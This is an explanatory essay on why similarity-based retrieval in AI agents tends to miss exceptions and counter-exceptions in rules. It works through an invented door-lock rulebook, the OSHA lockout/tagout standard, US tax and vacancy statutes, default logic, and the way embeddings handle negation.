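# Why similarity-based retrieval misses the exceptions in safety rules

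## How a retrieval-augmented agent finds a rule

A retrieval-augmented agent is a language model that searches a document collection and acts on the passages it gets back. Developers build such agents because a model's knowledge ends with its training and never included a company's internal files. *Retrieval-Augmented Generation in the Agentic Era* (Tang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes retrieval as the default way to supply information that the model's parameters do not hold. The documents are often rules, such as statutes, fire-safety instructions, company policies, or the agent's own operating policy.

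Most of these searches rank passages by how closely their text resembles the query. This works well for general rules, which usually describe the situations they govern, but less well for exceptions. A drafter can put an exception many pages from its rule and word it as a reference to a clause number, so that nothing in its text resembles the situation. An agent that finds the rule but misses the exception then acts on a rule that does not apply.

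Consider an invented rulebook for a building assistant, an agent that controls the door locks of a research institute. Among several hundred other provisions it contains these:

> Clause 12. The assistant shall release a door lock when a fire alarm is sounding.
>
> Clause 31. Clause 12 does not apply to the premises listed in Schedule B.
>
> Clause 47. Notwithstanding clause 31, the assistant shall release the lock if a person is known to be inside.
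>
> Schedule B. Labs 2.14 and 2.15.

When a fire alarm goes off, the assistant searches the rulebook with the query "The fire alarm is sounding in lab 2.14. Should I release the door lock?" Its answer depends on which provisions the search returns.

| Provisions the assistant has read | Answer |
|---|---|
| Clause 12 | Release the lock |
| Clauses 12 and 31, Schedule B | Keep it locked |
| Clauses 12, 31 and 47, Schedule B, with someone known to be inside | Release the lock |

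Clause 31 is an exception. Strictly, it only removes a duty, so the example assumes that a lock stays shut unless some clause requires its release. Clause 47 is a counter-exception, which restores the general rule for some of the cases that clause 31 removed. Both are defeaters, clauses that narrow, suspend or override what another clause requires. Drafters write defeaters in several forms. Schedule B lists the exempt premises, and without it the assistant learns that some premises are exempt but cannot tell which. Clause 47 matters even before anyone knows whether the lab is empty, because the query doesn't include this information and nothing else in the rulebook would prompt the assistant to find out.

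The query has eight content words: fire, alarm, sounding, lab, 2.14, release, door and lock. Clause 12 contains six of them, Clause 47 contains "release" and "lock", and Schedule B contains the lab number. Clause 31 shares only "the" and "in" with the query, yet it reverses the answer when the lab is empty.

A retrieval-augmented agent can miss an exception to a rule at four steps: when the developer builds the index, when the retriever scores the passages, when it keeps only the highest-scoring few, and when the model reads them.

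### Indexing

Before any query arrives, software cuts the documents into chunks, the units the system indexes and retrieves. The simplest method gives every chunk a fixed number of tokens (words or pieces of words), with some overlap between neighbours. OpenAI's *Retrieval*, the guide to a commercial search service, gives defaults of 800 tokens per chunk and an overlap of 400. The four provisions above total fewer than a hundred tokens, so if they were on one page, they would share a chunk and the problem would disappear. In a long rulebook, they are far apart. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) recommends cutting at meaningful boundaries such as sentences or sections. For simplicity, the rest of the example treats each provision as a separate chunk.

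Text can be lost at this step. Muthyam (2026), in *A Systems-Level Analysis of Sensitivity, Robustness, and Stability in Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, chunked about 21,000 paragraphs from a standard reading-comprehension dataset and discarded every chunk of twenty tokens or fewer as a clean-up measure. With 80-token chunks, this filter removed the answers to 23 of the 500 test questions before any search had run, compared with 3 for 140-token chunks. It mostly removed the short pieces left over at the ends of paragraphs, and a one-line schedule at the end of a document could easily be dropped in the same way. Chunking can also separate an exception from the rule it qualifies, which does harm even when both are kept.

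### Scoring

A dense retriever turns each chunk into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents the text, so that similar texts get nearby points. It does the same to the query and ranks the chunks by how close they lie to it. Maharjan and Yadav (2026), in *Chunking, Retrieval, and Re-ranking*, who built a question-answering system for policy documents of the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, use the most common measure of closeness, cosine similarity:

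$$\text{sim}(q,d) = \frac{E(q)\cdot E(d)}{\lVert E(q)\rVert \, \lVert E(d)\rVert}$$

Here $E(q)$ and $E(d)$ are the embeddings of the query and the chunk. The numerator is the sum of the products of their matching coordinates, and the denominator is the product of their lengths. The score is 1 when the embeddings point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles.

Suppose an embedding had only two coordinates, one for how much a text concerns fire and doors and one for how much it concerns the arrangement of the rulebook. Put the query at (4, 1), clause 12 at (3, 1) and clause 31 at (1, 4). Then

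$$\text{sim}(q, \text{clause 12}) = \frac{4\cdot 3 + 1\cdot 1}{\sqrt{17}\,\sqrt{10}} \approx 0.997, \qquad \text{sim}(q, \text{clause 31}) = \frac{4\cdot 1 + 1\cdot 4}{\sqrt{17}\,\sqrt{17}} \approx 0.47$$

A clause on the weekly testing of fire doors, at (2, 1), would score about 0.98. It is irrelevant to the question but would still rank far above clause 31, as would any other clause about doors or alarms. The arithmetic is the same for real embeddings, although they have hundreds of coordinates (384 in the model used by Muthyam and by Maharjan and Yadav) and nobody can label them so neatly.

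An embedding can match a query to a sentence that shares no words with it. OpenAI illustrates this with the query "When did we go to the moon?" A sentence about the first lunar landing in July 1969 has no words in common with the query but gets a cosine similarity of 65%, while a sentence about eating a moon cake shares several words and gets 28%. The first sentence scores higher because a lunar landing and a trip to the moon are the same subject. But clause 31 is connected to fire alarms only through the number 12, and one has to know what clause 12 requires to follow that connection.

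Leung, Belbahri and colleagues (2025) describe a similar failure in *Classifying and Addressing the Diversity of Errors in Retrieval-Augmented Generation Systems*. They asked their system why the Philippines is prone to typhoons. The chunk with the answer said "the country" instead of naming the Philippines. The retriever gave it a low score and returned a vaguer chunk that did use the name. "Clause 12" likewise refers to the fire rule without naming it, and the words around it give even fewer clues to what it means.

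Lexical retrieval ranks by shared words instead, usually with the BM25 formula. For each query word that occurs in a chunk, BM25 adds to the chunk's score. Rare words add more than common ones, and each repetition of a word adds less than the one before. BM25 also lowers the scores of long chunks, because they contain more words of every sort. On the lock query, clause 12 scores very high. Schedule B also scores high, since it is short and "2.14" is a rare string. Tang and colleagues consider lexical search the safer choice for identifiers like this. Clause 31 scores close to zero, because the words it shares with the query, "the" and "in", occur everywhere. So a lexical search may well return the rule and a bare list of two labs, but leave out the one sentence that connects them.

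Many systems run both searches and merge the rankings. *HAKARI-Bench* (Tateno, 2026), a benchmark of 551 retrieval tasks, does this with reciprocal rank fusion, which scores each chunk by adding $1/(100 + \text{rank})$ from each list. A chunk ranked first on both lists scores 2/101, about 0.020, and one ranked 300th on both scores 2/400, or 0.005. Fusion would help Schedule B, because one method ranks it high and the other low, but it doesn't help a passage that both rank low.

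Some systems also rewrite the query before they search. One of OpenAI's own examples turns a question about the safety regulations for transporting hazardous materials into "safety regulations for hazardous materials". This drops the word "transporting", and an exception might depend on that word. A rewriter that shortened the lock query to "door lock release fire alarm" would make it match clause 12 more closely and remove the lab number, the only part of the query that led to Schedule B. HyDE, another technique in the survey by Tang and colleagues, has a model invent a plausible answer and searches with that. A plausible answer to the lock query would closely resemble clause 12.

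### The cut at k, and reranking

The system keeps only the k highest-scoring chunks. OpenAI's search returns up to 10 results by default and up to 50 on request. According to OpenAI, its ready-made file search tool passes at most 20 chunks to the model. The developer can also set a minimum score, but this may exclude useful passages.

Recall@k measures what survives the cut:

$$\text{recall@}k = \frac{\text{needed passages among the first } k}{\text{all needed passages}}$$

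If lab 2.14 is empty, the right answer depends on clause 12, clause 31 and Schedule B. If the top ten results include clause 12 and Schedule B but not clause 31, recall@10 is two thirds, yet the assistant's answer is as wrong as it would be with clause 12 alone. Some evaluations use a more lenient measure. Muthyam counts a hit when any retrieved chunk comes from the right source paragraph, which is reasonable for questions with one source. For the lock query, such a measure would count retrieving clause 12 alone as a success.

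Tateno fused the two rankings for every query and kept the top 100 documents, which included on average about 87% of the relevant ones. Part of the shortfall is unavoidable, since some queries have more than 100 relevant documents. But Tateno had also shrunk the collections to about 10,000 documents at most, which makes the search easier. *Graph Topology Meets Energy-Driven Pathfinding* (2026) sorts 200 wrong answers from one question-answering system by cause. In 149 of them (74.5%), the first search put no document with the needed evidence in the top k, and in another 42 the language model made a mistake in its analysis. The 149 were complete misses. A search that returns the rule without its exception is a partial miss, which is harder to notice.

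Many systems therefore retrieve a large set of chunks first, then use a reranker, a slower model that reorders them before the system keeps a smaller set. The reranker is usually a cross-encoder, which reads the query and one chunk together and outputs a single relevance score. *Passage Re-ranking with BERT* (Nogueira and Cho, 2019) introduced the now standard form, in which BM25 fetches a thousand passages, the language model BERT scores each one, and the top ten or fifty go on to the answering stage. On a set of real web-search queries, this method scored 35.8 on MRR@10, compared with 16.5 for BM25 alone. MRR@10 depends only on the rank of the first relevant passage, and the queries had one relevant passage each on average, so the score is a poor guide to whether a reranker will also move up a second passage that qualifies the first.

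Shah, Badhe and Kathrotia (2026), in *Taxonomy of the Retrieval System Framework*, credit cross-encoders with catching negation and exact matches that embeddings often lose. Cross-encoders are slower, because each score depends on the query and cannot be computed in advance. The system therefore uses them only on a short list, and no reranker can recover a passage that the first search left off that list. Nogueira and Cho's model also scores each passage independently of the others. When it compares clause 31, "Clause 12 does not apply to the premises listed in Schedule B", with the lock query, nothing in the clause's text shows that it is relevant. Set-wise rerankers, described in *Comparative Analysis of Neural Retriever-Reranker Pipelines for Retrieval-Augmented Generation over Knowledge Graphs* (2026), process all the candidates in one pass and let each affect the scores of the rest.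 They could in principle connect clause 31 to clause 12, if both are on the list.

A reranker can also discard a passage needed for the answer. Leung and colleagues asked which of two defendants had the longer sentence. The first search found both sentences, but the reranker scored one below its threshold, and the model named the wrong man. In Maharjan and Yadav's policy system, a cross-encoder cut ten candidates to three. They report that the average faithfulness of the answers to the retrieved text rose from 0.62 to 0.80, but their ten itemised scores average 0.70. Faithfulness fell on three of the ten questions. Ten questions are too few to show much more than that reranking can hurt as well as help.

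### Reading, and searching again

The surviving chunks go into the prompt, usually one after another, and the model writes its answer or takes its action. The model may still overlook an exception or connect it with the wrong rule. Leung and colleagues record a case in which the model conflated facts about two defendants.

Raising k can bring in more of the needed evidence but make the answers worse. When Muthyam raised it from 3 to 5, the hit rate rose from 0.78 to 0.83, but answer quality (F1, the word overlap with the correct answer) fell from 0.54 to 0.43. The model was FLAN T5-base, which is small and old, and was limited to 512 input tokens in this set-up. At k = 5 the average input was already 470 tokens, so some of the evidence may have been cut off. Current models can read far longer prompts, so the size of this drop doesn't predict how they would perform.

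So far, the steps run once, in a fixed order. Tang and colleagues reserve the word "agentic" for systems in which the model decides what to search for, how often, and when to stop. The model then has a chance to correct a bad first search. In *Is Grep All You Need?*, Sen, Kasturi and colleagues (2026) gave several such agents 116 questions about long conversations and let them write their own queries. Some runs allowed only embedding search and others only grep, a tool that finds exact strings of characters. When the results came straight back into the agent's conversation, grep did better with every combination of model and agent software, by margins from under 2 percentage points to 23. When the results went to a file that the agent had to open, embedding search did better in half of the combinations.

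Those questions were about remembered facts, and rules may behave differently, but exact search fits the invented rulebook well. An agent that has read clause 12 can search for "clause 12" and find clause 31, which names Schedule B. Searching for "clause 31" then leads to clause 47. But clause 12 gives the agent no reason to run these searches, because it reads as a complete instruction that fits the case. Clause 12 alone would very likely pass the check in *Graph Topology Meets Energy-Driven Pathfinding*, where a model approves the retrieved text only if confident that the question "can be fully answered from the context".

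## How laws and policies write exceptions

Clause 12 reads as a complete instruction because the drafter put its exception somewhere else. Legislative drafters separate rules from exceptions on purpose. *Introduction to Legislative Drafting* (2026), a guide from the House Office of the Legislative Counsel, whose lawyers draft bills for the US House of Representatives, provides a template that opens with a general rule giving "the main message", followed by exceptions, special rules, transitional rules and, near the end, definitions. A person reading such a bill from top to bottom learns the rule first and its limits soon after. A search that returns single passages loses the benefit of this order, and the drafters admit that they do not always follow it.

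### Where an exception can stand

The exemption for labs 2.14 and 2.15 in the invented rulebook could take any of the forms below, with much the same effect on the locks.

| Place | Possible wording |
|---|---|
| The rule's own sentence | The assistant shall release a door lock when a fire alarm is sounding, except in labs 2.14 and 2.15. |
| A proviso | ...when a fire alarm is sounding, provided that the door does not lead to lab 2.14 or 2.15. |
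| A later clause | Clause 12 does not apply to labs 2.14 and 2.15. |
| A scope section | This Part covers all premises except labs 2.14 and 2.15. |
| A definition | "Door lock" means an electronic lock on any door other than those of labs 2.14 and 2.15. |
| A schedule | Clause 12 does not apply to the premises listed in Schedule B. |
| Another document | (In the biosafety manual) Labs 2.14 and 2.15 stay locked during a fire alarm. |
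| Nowhere | A clause on containment labs requires closed doors at all times, and the reader has to work out that it prevails over clause 12. |

An exception in the rule's own sentence is the easiest to retrieve, because a chunk that contains the rule will nearly always contain the exception too. A proviso is usually retrieved with its rule too, but its meaning is less certain. According to *Understanding Federal Legislation*, the Congressional Research Service's guide to reading US bills, "provided that" can introduce an exception, a condition or a supplementary rule. According to a treatise it cites, legislators have often used "provided" to mean "and", especially in late amendments, so a court cannot be sure they meant to limit anything.

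Exceptions in later clauses often appear directly below the rule, under a heading such as "Exceptions", but not always, according to the Congressional Research Service. Scope sections and definitions are harder to connect with the rules they limit. A scope section can make a whole group of rules inapplicable without mentioning any of them, and a definition can narrow a rule without changing its wording. In *Towards Formalizing Statute Law as Default Logic through Automatic Semantic Parsing*, Pertierra, Lawsky and colleagues searched the Internal Revenue Code, the main US tax statute, for the phrases that drafters use to define terms and found 4,710 matches. Some of these definitions state what a term "does not include", so they act as exceptions without being labeled as such.

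When an exception is written as a schedule or list, each item names a class of things, but the words that give the item legal force are above it or in another clause. *Beyond Probabilistic Similarity* (de Martim, 2026) gives an example from article 150 of the Brazilian constitution, where one item names religious entities and temples. Only the article's opening words show that the item is part of a prohibition and whom the prohibition binds, so the item has no legal consequence when it is retrieved alone.

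Sometimes editors separate a rule from its exception after the law is written. They sort new US statutes by subject into the United States Code, which often splits a statute across different parts of the Code, according to the House Office of the Legislative Counsel. A temporary or narrow provision may end up in a note or an appendix, or stay out of the Code entirely. Exceptions are often narrow or temporary, so a collection built only from the main text of the Code could contain a rule without its exception.

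Even when the retriever finds an exception, another provision may determine what that exception covers. US military law sets a time limit on prosecutions but exempts offences "punishable by death". Three former service members convicted of rape argued that they had been prosecuted too late. The US Supreme Court ruled against them in *United States v. Briggs* (2020) because a different section of the military code allowed the death penalty for rape.

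Some exceptions are unwritten. When two rules conflict and neither mentions the other, lawyers apply general principles: a more specific rule prevails over a more general one, a later rule over an earlier one, and a higher authority over a lower one. US courts are reluctant to let a later statute override an earlier one, and try to read both so that each keeps some effect. Such conflicts are not rare. Marks (2026), in *SSRN Review Roundup*, calls the tax code far from logically consistent and says official guidance resolves some of its problems but makes others worse.

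*Geier v. American Honda* (2000), another case in the Congressional Research Service guide, shows how far an unstated exception can depart from the text. A person injured in a car without a driver-side airbag sued the manufacturer under state law. Under the federal statute, a manufacturer that met the federal standard could still be liable at common law, which seems to allow this claim. The Supreme Court blocked it because the federal standard had deliberately let manufacturers choose among several restraint devices, and a state-law duty to install airbags would have conflicted with that choice. Four justices dissented, and an agent with every relevant clause in front of it could easily have given the opposite answer. De Martim argues that a retrieval system should not silently infer repeals that no statute declares, and should either rely on an authoritative decision or flag the question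 for a lawyer.

Company policies use the same devices. In *From Statute to Control Flow*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) collected rule texts in Chinese and English. The English texts come from US tax law, the EU's data-protection regulation and company terms, and all contain explicit exception wording. The researchers divided the whole collection, most of it Chinese law, into 5,543 units and found that 3% depended on a reference to another article. The share is probably higher in a working rulebook, because they preferred provisions that made sense on their own.

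### "Subject to" and "notwithstanding"

To show which of two rules prevails, drafters normally put "subject to" in the rule that gives way or "notwithstanding" in the rule that prevails. The legal effect can be the same, but the cross-reference appears in a different rule. If clause 12 began "Subject to clause 31, the assistant shall release a door lock", an agent that found clause 12 would know that the clause was incomplete and that it should fetch clause 31 next. In the actual rulebook, clause 47 begins "Notwithstanding clause 31", and clause 31 names clause 12, the rule it limits, but clause 12 refers to neither of them.

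"Except as provided in" works like "subject to". The US pension statute ERISA uses the phrase in a chain. Section 514(a) overrides state laws on employee benefit plans "except as provided in subsection (b)". Subsection (b) preserves state laws that regulate insurance, banking or securities, "except as provided in subparagraph (B)". A reader who starts at the general rule can follow these references from each layer to the next.

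A "notwithstanding" clause is harder to interpret, because the provision it names may not be the only one it affects. The U.S. Supreme Court's *National Labor Relations Board v. SW General, Inc* (2017) concerned a statute on vacant federal offices, which has four relevant layers:

- Subsection (a)(1) provides that the first assistant to a vacant office "shall perform" its duties.
- Subsections (a)(2) and (a)(3) let the president choose certain other officials instead, "notwithstanding paragraph (1)".
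- Subsection (b)(1) bars a person from acting in an office after being nominated to fill it permanently, unless that person has recently served at least 90 days as first assistant. It begins "Notwithstanding subsection (a)(1)".
- Subsection (b)(2) exempts first assistants whose own post requires Senate approval.

The president chose Lafe Solomon under (a)(3) as acting general counsel of the National Labor Relations Board, and later nominated him for the permanent post. While he was still serving in the acting role, an official using his authority issued a complaint against an ambulance company, which replied that (b)(1) had disqualified him. The Board argued that (b)(1) restricts only first assistants, because its "notwithstanding" clause mentions only (a)(1). The Court disagreed and held that (b)(1) applied to Solomon too. A "notwithstanding" clause establishes which provision prevails in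 a particular conflict, and leaving other provisions out of the clause does not exempt them. Congress had reason to single out (a)(1), because the word "shall" there might otherwise have seemed to override the bar.

If a developer had stored this statute as a set of links, with one from (b)(1) to (a)(1), an agent that started from (a)(3) would have found no link to the bar. It would have concluded, like the Board, that Solomon could stay. Broader wording, such as "notwithstanding any other provision of law", gives a retrieval system no clause number to follow. According to the Hobnob Blog, from a firm that trains legislative drafters, that phrase can also override too few laws or too many.

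### The lockout rule, from its official text

Before a worker repairs a machine, someone has to make sure that nobody can start it. In lockout, the worker shuts off the energy supply and locks the switch or valve, while tagout uses a warning tag instead of a lock. OSHA, the federal agency for workplace safety, sets out the US rule in *The control of hazardous energy (lockout/tagout)*, section 1910.147 of title 29 of the Code of Federal Regulations.

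Suppose a worker opens a guard during a production run to make a small adjustment to a cutting tool, as operators of this machine do many times a day. A reader's conclusion about whether the employer must isolate the machine from its energy supply depends on how much of the standard they have read. Each row of the table adds another part of the standard to the rows above it.

| Text | Must the machine be isolated? |
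|---|---|
| (c)(1): isolation must come before any servicing or maintenance | Yes |
| (a)(2)(ii), first sentence: the standard does not cover normal production | Apparently not |
| (a)(2)(ii), second sentence: it does cover servicing during production if the worker has to bypass a guard or reach into a danger zone | Yes |
| Note to (a)(2)(ii): it does not cover minor adjustments that are routine, repetitive and integral to production | No |
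| Proviso in the note: the work must use other measures that protect the worker effectively | Only if those measures are missing |

The duty is in paragraph (c), and all the other layers are in paragraph (a), "Scope, application, and purpose". More than 700 words separate the note from the duty, which applies to "any servicing or maintenance" and does not refer back to paragraph (a). The definition of servicing in paragraph (b) also expressly includes adjustments and tool changes, so an agent that looked it up to check the duty would find that it confirmed the agent's first answer.

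This exception is still easier to retrieve than clause 31. The note describes its subject in ordinary words, "minor tool changes and adjustments", so a search about adjusting a tool could well return it. Its condition is harder to look up, because the note refers to Subpart O, a separate set of rules on machine guarding, for what counts as effective protection. eCFR's *Machinery and Machine Guarding* shows that Subpart O begins with its own definitions, some of which apply to only two of its sections. OSHA's *Lockout/Tagout*, an online guide, explains the condition as proper guarding of the danger zones. OSHA also answers employers' questions in interpretation letters, and its list includes at least seven on paragraph (a)(2)(ii) alone. One concerns a machine that sorts mail, and another concerns whether a lockable on/off switch gives enough protection.

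Missing some layers is more dangerous than missing others. An agent that has only paragraph (c)(1) will stop the machine unnecessarily, which wastes time. An agent that has the note but not the proviso may tell a worker to reach into a live machine with no other protection.

Paragraph (b) defines an energy isolating device as one that physically prevents the release of energy, and then excludes push buttons, selector switches and similar controls. Pressing the stop button therefore does not isolate a machine, but someone who reads only the duty in paragraph (c)(1) would not learn this. One exclusion from the whole standard reads only "Construction and agriculture employment". If it is stored as a separate chunk, it could equally be read as an item on a list of industries that the standard covers.

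### Nested exceptions in a tax statute

Section 163 of the Internal Revenue Code, which covers the deduction of interest payments, puts most of its layers of exceptions inside a definition. The Ninth Circuit federal appeals court described the section as "definitions within definitions and exceptions upon exceptions". Subsection (a) makes interest deductible. Subsection (h)(1) removes the deduction for personal interest, unless the taxpayer is a corporation. Subsection (h)(2) then defines personal interest as all interest "other than" the kinds on a list. The list includes interest on business debts and "qualified residence interest", which covers many home mortgages and has its own definition in subsection (h)(3).

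An employed nurse borrows money to buy equipment for work. Subsection (a) allows a deduction for the interest, but (h)(1) disallows it if the interest is personal. The list in (h)(2) of interest that is not personal includes interest on business debt, but a parenthesis in that item leaves out the business of "performing services as an employee". The nurse's interest is therefore personal and can't be deducted. The parenthesis that decides the case is about a dozen words in the middle of a definition, and it doesn't contain the word "exception", so a search for exceptions to the interest deduction would have little to match.

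### Defeasible rules

Philosophers and logicians call a rule or a conclusion defeasible if further information can defeat it. Lawsky (2017) points out in *A Logic for Statutes* that the word comes from the law. The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart brought it into philosophy in the late 1940s, with contracts as a main example. An offer, an acceptance and something given in return are normally enough for a valid contract, but fraud, duress or insanity can defeat it. Hart argued that a list of positive conditions must end with the word "unless" to explain what a contract is.

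The philosopher John Pollock later distinguished two kinds of defeater. If something looks red, that is a reason to believe it is red. A rebutting defeater is a reason for the opposite conclusion, such as a reliable witness's report that the thing is white. An undercutting defeater stops the original reason from supporting the conclusion. If a red lamp is shining on the thing, looking red is no longer a reason to believe it is red, though it may still be red.

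Exceptions in rules divide in the same way. The bar on nominees in the vacancies statute is a rebutting defeater, since it forbids what the general rule requires. Clause 31 is an undercutting defeater, since it makes clause 12 inapplicable to the listed labs but does not order anyone to keep them locked. The difference matters when another rule also applies. If another clause required the assistant to release any lock on the fire brigade's orders, clause 31 would leave that duty intact, and the assistant should open lab 2.14 when the brigade asks. A clause requiring the lab to stay locked would conflict with the brigade's order, and someone would have to decide which prevails. The lockout exemption is also undercutting, since it removes minor servicing from one standard but leaves the guarding rules in Subpart O in force.

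In the 1990s, Henry Prakken and Giovanni Sartor developed a formal model of legal argument in which the ranking of two rules can also be disputed. One party may argue that the more specific rule prevails and the other that the later rule does, and either claim can be defeated like any other argument. An agent that finds two conflicting clauses may therefore need a third text that covers how to rank them and resembles neither clause.

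#### Non-monotonicity

Standard logic has no room for defeat. Write $\Gamma \vdash \varphi$ for "the conclusion $\varphi$ follows from the set of premises $\Gamma$". For any further premises $\Delta$,

$$\text{if } \Gamma \vdash \varphi, \text{ then } \Gamma \cup \Delta \vdash \varphi.$$

This property is called monotonicity. Non-monotonic reasoning lacks it. If $\vdash_d$ stands for "follows by default", there are cases in which

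$$\Gamma \vdash_d \varphi \quad \text{but} \quad \Gamma \cup \{\psi\} \nvdash_d \varphi.$$

Because rules are defeasible, a conclusion can follow from the rules a search retrieves and still be wrong under the whole rulebook, and the retrieved rules may not reveal the error. If rules were monotonic, every conclusion that followed from the retrieved rules would also follow from the whole rulebook, and the worst a poor search could do is leave a question unanswered.

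Lawsky argues that statutes are best modelled in default logic, a non-monotonic logic that ranks its rules. In Lawsky's version, the reasoner starts from the facts and considers the rules one at a time, strongest first, accepting each rule unless it would contradict what has already been accepted. A review on Jotwell, a site about new legal scholarship, describes two orders of rules: default rules of the form "if this, then that", and priority rules that rank them. Phrases such as "notwithstanding" and "does not apply" express priority rules.

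For the invented rulebook, take a case in which the alarm is sounding, the lab is listed in Schedule B, and someone is known to be inside. The default rules are

$$
\begin{aligned}
\delta_{47}&: \text{Inside} \rightarrow \text{Release}\\
\delta_{31}&: \text{Listed} \rightarrow \lnot\text{Release}\\
\delta_{12}&: \text{Alarm} \rightarrow \text{Release}
\end{aligned}
$$

with the strongest at the top. (The second line turns clause 31 into a rebutting defeater. This is harmless here, since the locks stay shut by default.) With all three rules, $\delta_{47}$ comes first and yields Release. Rule $\delta_{31}$ would contradict this, so the reasoner leaves it out, and $\delta_{12}$ adds nothing new. Without clause 47, $\delta_{31}$ comes first and the door stays locked. With clause 12 alone, the answer is Release again. The facts are the same throughout and only the set of clauses has grown, yet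 the answer has changed twice. The agent that read only clause 12 was right by luck, and would have given the same answer for an empty lab.

### Is an exception part of the rule?

Not everyone accepts that rules need a special logic. On the opposing view, clause 12 is only a fragment, and the real rule is what one gets by putting all the fragments together:

$$\text{Alarm} \land \lnot(\text{Listed} \land \lnot\text{Inside}) \rightarrow \text{Release}$$

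An exception can be written as a condition with "not" in front of it, which standard logic can handle. This fits a common assumption in legal scholarship, which Lawsky reports but rejects, that applying a statute is roughly a matter of deduction once the meaning of its terms is settled. Chen and colleagues use the same construction in software. For a general rule with exceptions triggered by $T_1, \dots, T_k$, they add the condition $\lnot(T_1 \lor \dots \lor T_k)$ to the general rule so that software can run it without a hidden ranking.

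When the exceptions are all known and their ranking is settled, both views lead to the same verdicts. Lawsky objects that the complete rule no longer has the structure of the law. Readers cannot see the decisions about priority used to build it, and lawyers and drafters do not reason in that form. Gordon, who designed Oblog-2 for legal expert systems, kept general rules and exceptions separate for a related reason, since statutes are often written that way. Hart's point about contracts also counts against the complete rule, because nobody can write out exceptions that courts have not yet recognised.

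Drafters also use exceptions to decide who has to prove what, and rewriting an exception as a plain "not" condition loses this information. If a machine can be locked, the lockout standard requires a lock "unless the employer can demonstrate" that tags protect workers fully. If nobody knows whether tags are good enough, the employer must use locks. A condition that read "if tags do not protect workers fully" would not settle that case. In tax law, whether something is treated as an exception or as outside the rule from the start can affect who wins. According to Tax Notes (2019), New York courts long distinguished exclusions, which were never within a tax, from exemptions, which remove something that would otherwise be taxed. The boundary was not always clear, and a decision that changed the courts' approach favoured the state's tax department.

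If clause 12 is a fragment of a rule, as the complete-rule view holds, the developer should assemble the whole rule before building the index. A search for fire alarms would then return the exceptions along with the duty, and a person would have time to check the assembled rule well before any alarm. But someone would still have to find every exception once and look again after each amendment. Exceptions that no text states would still be missing.

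The two views also lead an agent to act differently when its search misses part of the policy. Suppose the assistant has found clauses 12 and 31 but not Schedule B, and does not know whether anyone is inside. If it treats the exception as a condition of the rule, it cannot release any lock until it has shown that the room is not listed, and people could be trapped in an ordinary office. If it treats clause 12 as a default, it releases every lock, including the one on lab 2.14. For each rule, a developer has to choose the error that would do less harm.

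## Why a similarity score does not show that one clause overrides another

An agent that always found every clause bearing on its case would spare the developer that choice, and better embedding models might seem the way to build one. But part of the problem lies in how retrievers score chunks, and a better model that scored them in the same way would still have it. The argument takes three steps:

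1. A retriever gives each chunk a score $s(q,d)$ that depends on the query $q$ and the text of the chunk $d$.
2. Clause 31 matters to the lock query only because it disapplies clause 12, and clause 12 concerns fire alarms. Nothing in the query or in clause 31 reveals what clause 12 concerns.
3. The score of clause 31 therefore cannot depend on the fact that makes it relevant.

A second building could have the same rulebook, but with the numbers of the fire alarm clause and a plant-watering clause swapped. Clause 31 is word for word the same, so the lock query gives it the same score in both buildings, even though it determines the answer in the first and only exempts two labs from plant watering in the second. A retriever could return clause 31 in both buildings to be safe, but by the same reasoning it would have to return every clause of the form "Clause N does not apply to..." for every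 query. In a long rulebook, these would fill the top ten places.

The swap leaves BM25 scores unchanged too, because the collection contains the same words as before. It also does not change the scores from a cross-encoder that scores one chunk at a time. The argument does not apply to a set-wise reranker, which takes all the candidates as input, if clause 31 is among them. It also does not apply if software adds a description of clause 12 to the text of clause 31 before indexing, because that changes $d$.

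Comparing the clauses with each other, instead of with the query, would not show which one prevails. Cosine similarity is symmetric, so clause 47 is as similar to clause 31 as clause 31 is to clause 47, whereas overriding goes in only one direction. A high score between two clauses is some evidence that they concern the same subject, but a program would need other information to determine which one overrides the other.

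Retrievers may still find some exceptions. Suppose clause 31 read "The assistant shall not release a door lock in lab 2.14 or 2.15 when a fire alarm is sounding". It would contain all eight content words of the lock query, two more than clause 12, and would probably rank first. Nguy (2026) reports in *Can Semantic Geometry Teach an AI Judgement?* that in a synthetic rulebook whose policies shared key terms with the actions they governed, a simple word-overlap search found every policy that blocked an action. We should therefore expect retrievers to have trouble with exceptions that work by reference, such as clause 31 as actually written, and much less trouble with those that restate the situation.

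### Why "not" and "unless" move an embedding so little

An exception that repeats the rule's words is easy to find, but its embedding lies close to the rule's even though the two give opposite instructions. *Learning Robust Negation Text Representations* (Truong, Verspoor and colleagues, 2025) used MPNet, a widely used embedding model, to compare the sentence "Global warming is real" with several others. "Global warming is a hoax" had a cosine similarity of 0.81, and "There is no doubt that global warming is real" had 0.78, so the model placed the contradiction slightly closer than the agreement.

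*Enhancing Negation Awareness in Universal Text Embeddings* (Cao, 2025) reports a similar comparison with nine newer models, measuring the similarity of "Polar bear DNA may help fight obesity" to a paraphrase and to its negation. Eight models scored the negation as more similar, and the ninth gave both the same score. In a larger set of sentence pairs that people had rated as roughly equivalent, a sentence was closer to its negation than to the other sentence in its pair 52% of the time. The models thus scored a negated sentence as about as similar to the original as a loose paraphrase.

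One possible cause is pooling, the step that turns many vectors into one. An encoder first produces a vector for each token. It then either averages them or keeps only the vector of a special token that stands for the whole text. With averaging, a text of $n$ tokens with vectors $e_1, \dots, e_n$ gets the embedding

$$E = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} e_i .$$

If one adds the token "not", with vector $x$, and the other vectors stay as they were, the embedding moves by

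$$E' - E = \frac{x - E}{n+1}.$$

When every token vector has length 1, this shift has a length of at most $2/(n+1)$, which is 0.1 for a sentence of nineteen tokens. The limit is lower for longer chunks. But the encoder adjusts each token's vector to its context, so "not" could in principle change all the other vectors too, and shift even their average by a large amount. Whether it does depends on the training objective.

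Developers usually train retrievers by contrastive learning. They take a batch of queries, each with a matching passage, and adjust the model so that each query lies close to its own passage and far from the rest. A common loss for one query is

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \frac{e^{\,\text{sim}(q,\,p^+)/\tau}}{\sum_{j=1}^{B} e^{\,\text{sim}(q,\,p_j)/\tau}},$$

where $p^+$ is the matching passage, $p_1, \dots, p_B$ are all the passages in the batch including the match, and $\tau$ is a constant that controls how heavily near misses count. A query about fire alarms might share its batch with passages about parking, payroll and annual leave. The model can pick out the right passage by subject alone, and gains almost nothing from recording whether it contains "shall" or "shall not". Shah and colleagues note that random negatives of this kind teach only a coarse separation of topics. Many developers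 therefore add hard negatives, often passages that BM25 ranks high but that don't answer the query. These share words with the query, but few of them are likely to be contradictions of the right answer.

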